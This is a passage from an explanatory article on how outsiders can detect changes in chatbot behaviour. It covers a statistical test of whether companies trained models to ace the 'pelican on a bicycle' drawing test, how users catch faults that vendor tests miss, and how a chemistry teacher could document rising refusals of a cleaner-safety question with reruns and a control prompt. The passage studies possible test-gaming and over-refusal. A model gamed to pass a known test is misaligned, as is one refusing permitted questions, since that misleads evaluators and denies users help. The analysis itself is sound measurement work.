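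Pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, so Castillo also used a regression that allows for the difficulty of each combination. He looked for any company whose model did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together. Of the 21 effects he tested, one was significant at the 5 per cent level, which is about what chance would produce. The largest boost for a pelican on a bicycle was 0.35 points, for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and it was not significant ($P$ = 0.12).

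This is good evidence against blatant training for the test, but not against a modest boost. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so a boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points for the experiment to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The regression also compares each company with the average of all seven. If all of them had trained on pelicans equally, the improvement would look like pelicans on bicycles being easy to draw. The low ranking makes that unlikely but can't rule it out.

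Castillo points out that the experiment can't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which he says Google does openly. A Hacker News commenter reports that some models draw well-known test scenes better than equally odd scenes that nobody uses as tests. That could be a sign of more general training on such scenes, but it is another anecdote.

### What users find that planned tests miss

Despite all this, users have often found real faults before OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests did. This was true of most of the faults that the two companies later explained in incident reports. One Claude Code bug affected only idle sessions, a condition that Anthropic's tests had missed. When Willison read the company's explanation, he had 11 idle sessions open, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

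No fixed set of prompts covers everything people do with a chatbot. AI Watchman uses encyclopedia articles, so it can't detect that a model has started arguing with novelists about aliens. Users also test the complete app, which API monitors don't cover. If an update worsens responses to only a small subset of prompts, as OpenAI said could happen, someone among millions of users is much more likely to encounter the problem than a tester with 200 prompts.

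A change in the number of complaints can be informative even though complaints are a biased sample. In the example of the 10,000 users, suppose the refusal rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent between March and June. The number who see an answer followed by a refusal then rises from 475 to 1,900. If people are as willing to post as before, complaints increase from 95 to 380. A steady number of complaints may be normal for an unchanged model, but a sudden fourfold increase needs an explanation. A newspaper article may have encouraged more people to complain, so a developer still has to investigate.

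A single saved answer can prove that a model is able to do something, or disprove the claim that it always refuses. To show that the model refuses *more often*, the user needs more than one answer.

### A record that others can use

A rerun becomes useful to other people when they can repeat it. The chemistry teacher could record her June test like this:

| Item | Her record |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The full prompt, copied and pasted, including any typing errors |
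| Date | Day, time and time zone of every run |
| Version | The name in the app's menu and, if the app shows it, the model that answered |
| Access path | Web app, free plan, web search and memory switched off |
| Conversation | A new one for every run |
| Runs | 20, with every result counted |
| Control prompt | "Which kitchen ingredients fizz when mixed?", also 20 times |
| Output | The complete text of all 40 answers |

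An API user can save much of this automatically. A record of a pelican drawing posted under Willison's username (simonw, 2026) includes the time, the prompt, the full answer and the level of reasoning. It also lists the requested model name and the name the service resolved it to, which would help reveal a redirected alias.

The control prompt has the same form as the real one but a harmless subject. If the app refuses both, the problem has little to do with poisonous gas, and the teacher should look at her account or the app. If it refuses only the question about cleaners, the subject or the wording is the likely reason. The control can't show whether the app treated the question differently in March.

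The refusal that made her suspicious shouldn't count as one of the 20 runs, because she would not have started the test without it. If all 20 new runs end in refusal, the true refusal rate in June is very probably above 80 per cent. Her only evidence from March is the one answer she remembers. If the system has not changed and only one of the 21 runs gives an answer, that answer is equally likely to come at any point in the series. It would therefore come first about one time in 21, which is just under the usual 5 per cent threshold.

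But the teacher is only testing this prompt because it worked in March, so the selection effect applies again. Suppose the model has always refused it 95 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 people who tried it in both months, 475 would still have got a lucky answer in March and a refusal in June. If they each reran it 20 times, about 170 of them would get only refusals, which would look like convincing evidence of a change. Several saved runs from March would have shown that the answer was lucky. The teacher can't collect those now, but if she keeps her 40 answers from June, she will have a baseline for the next time she suspects a change.
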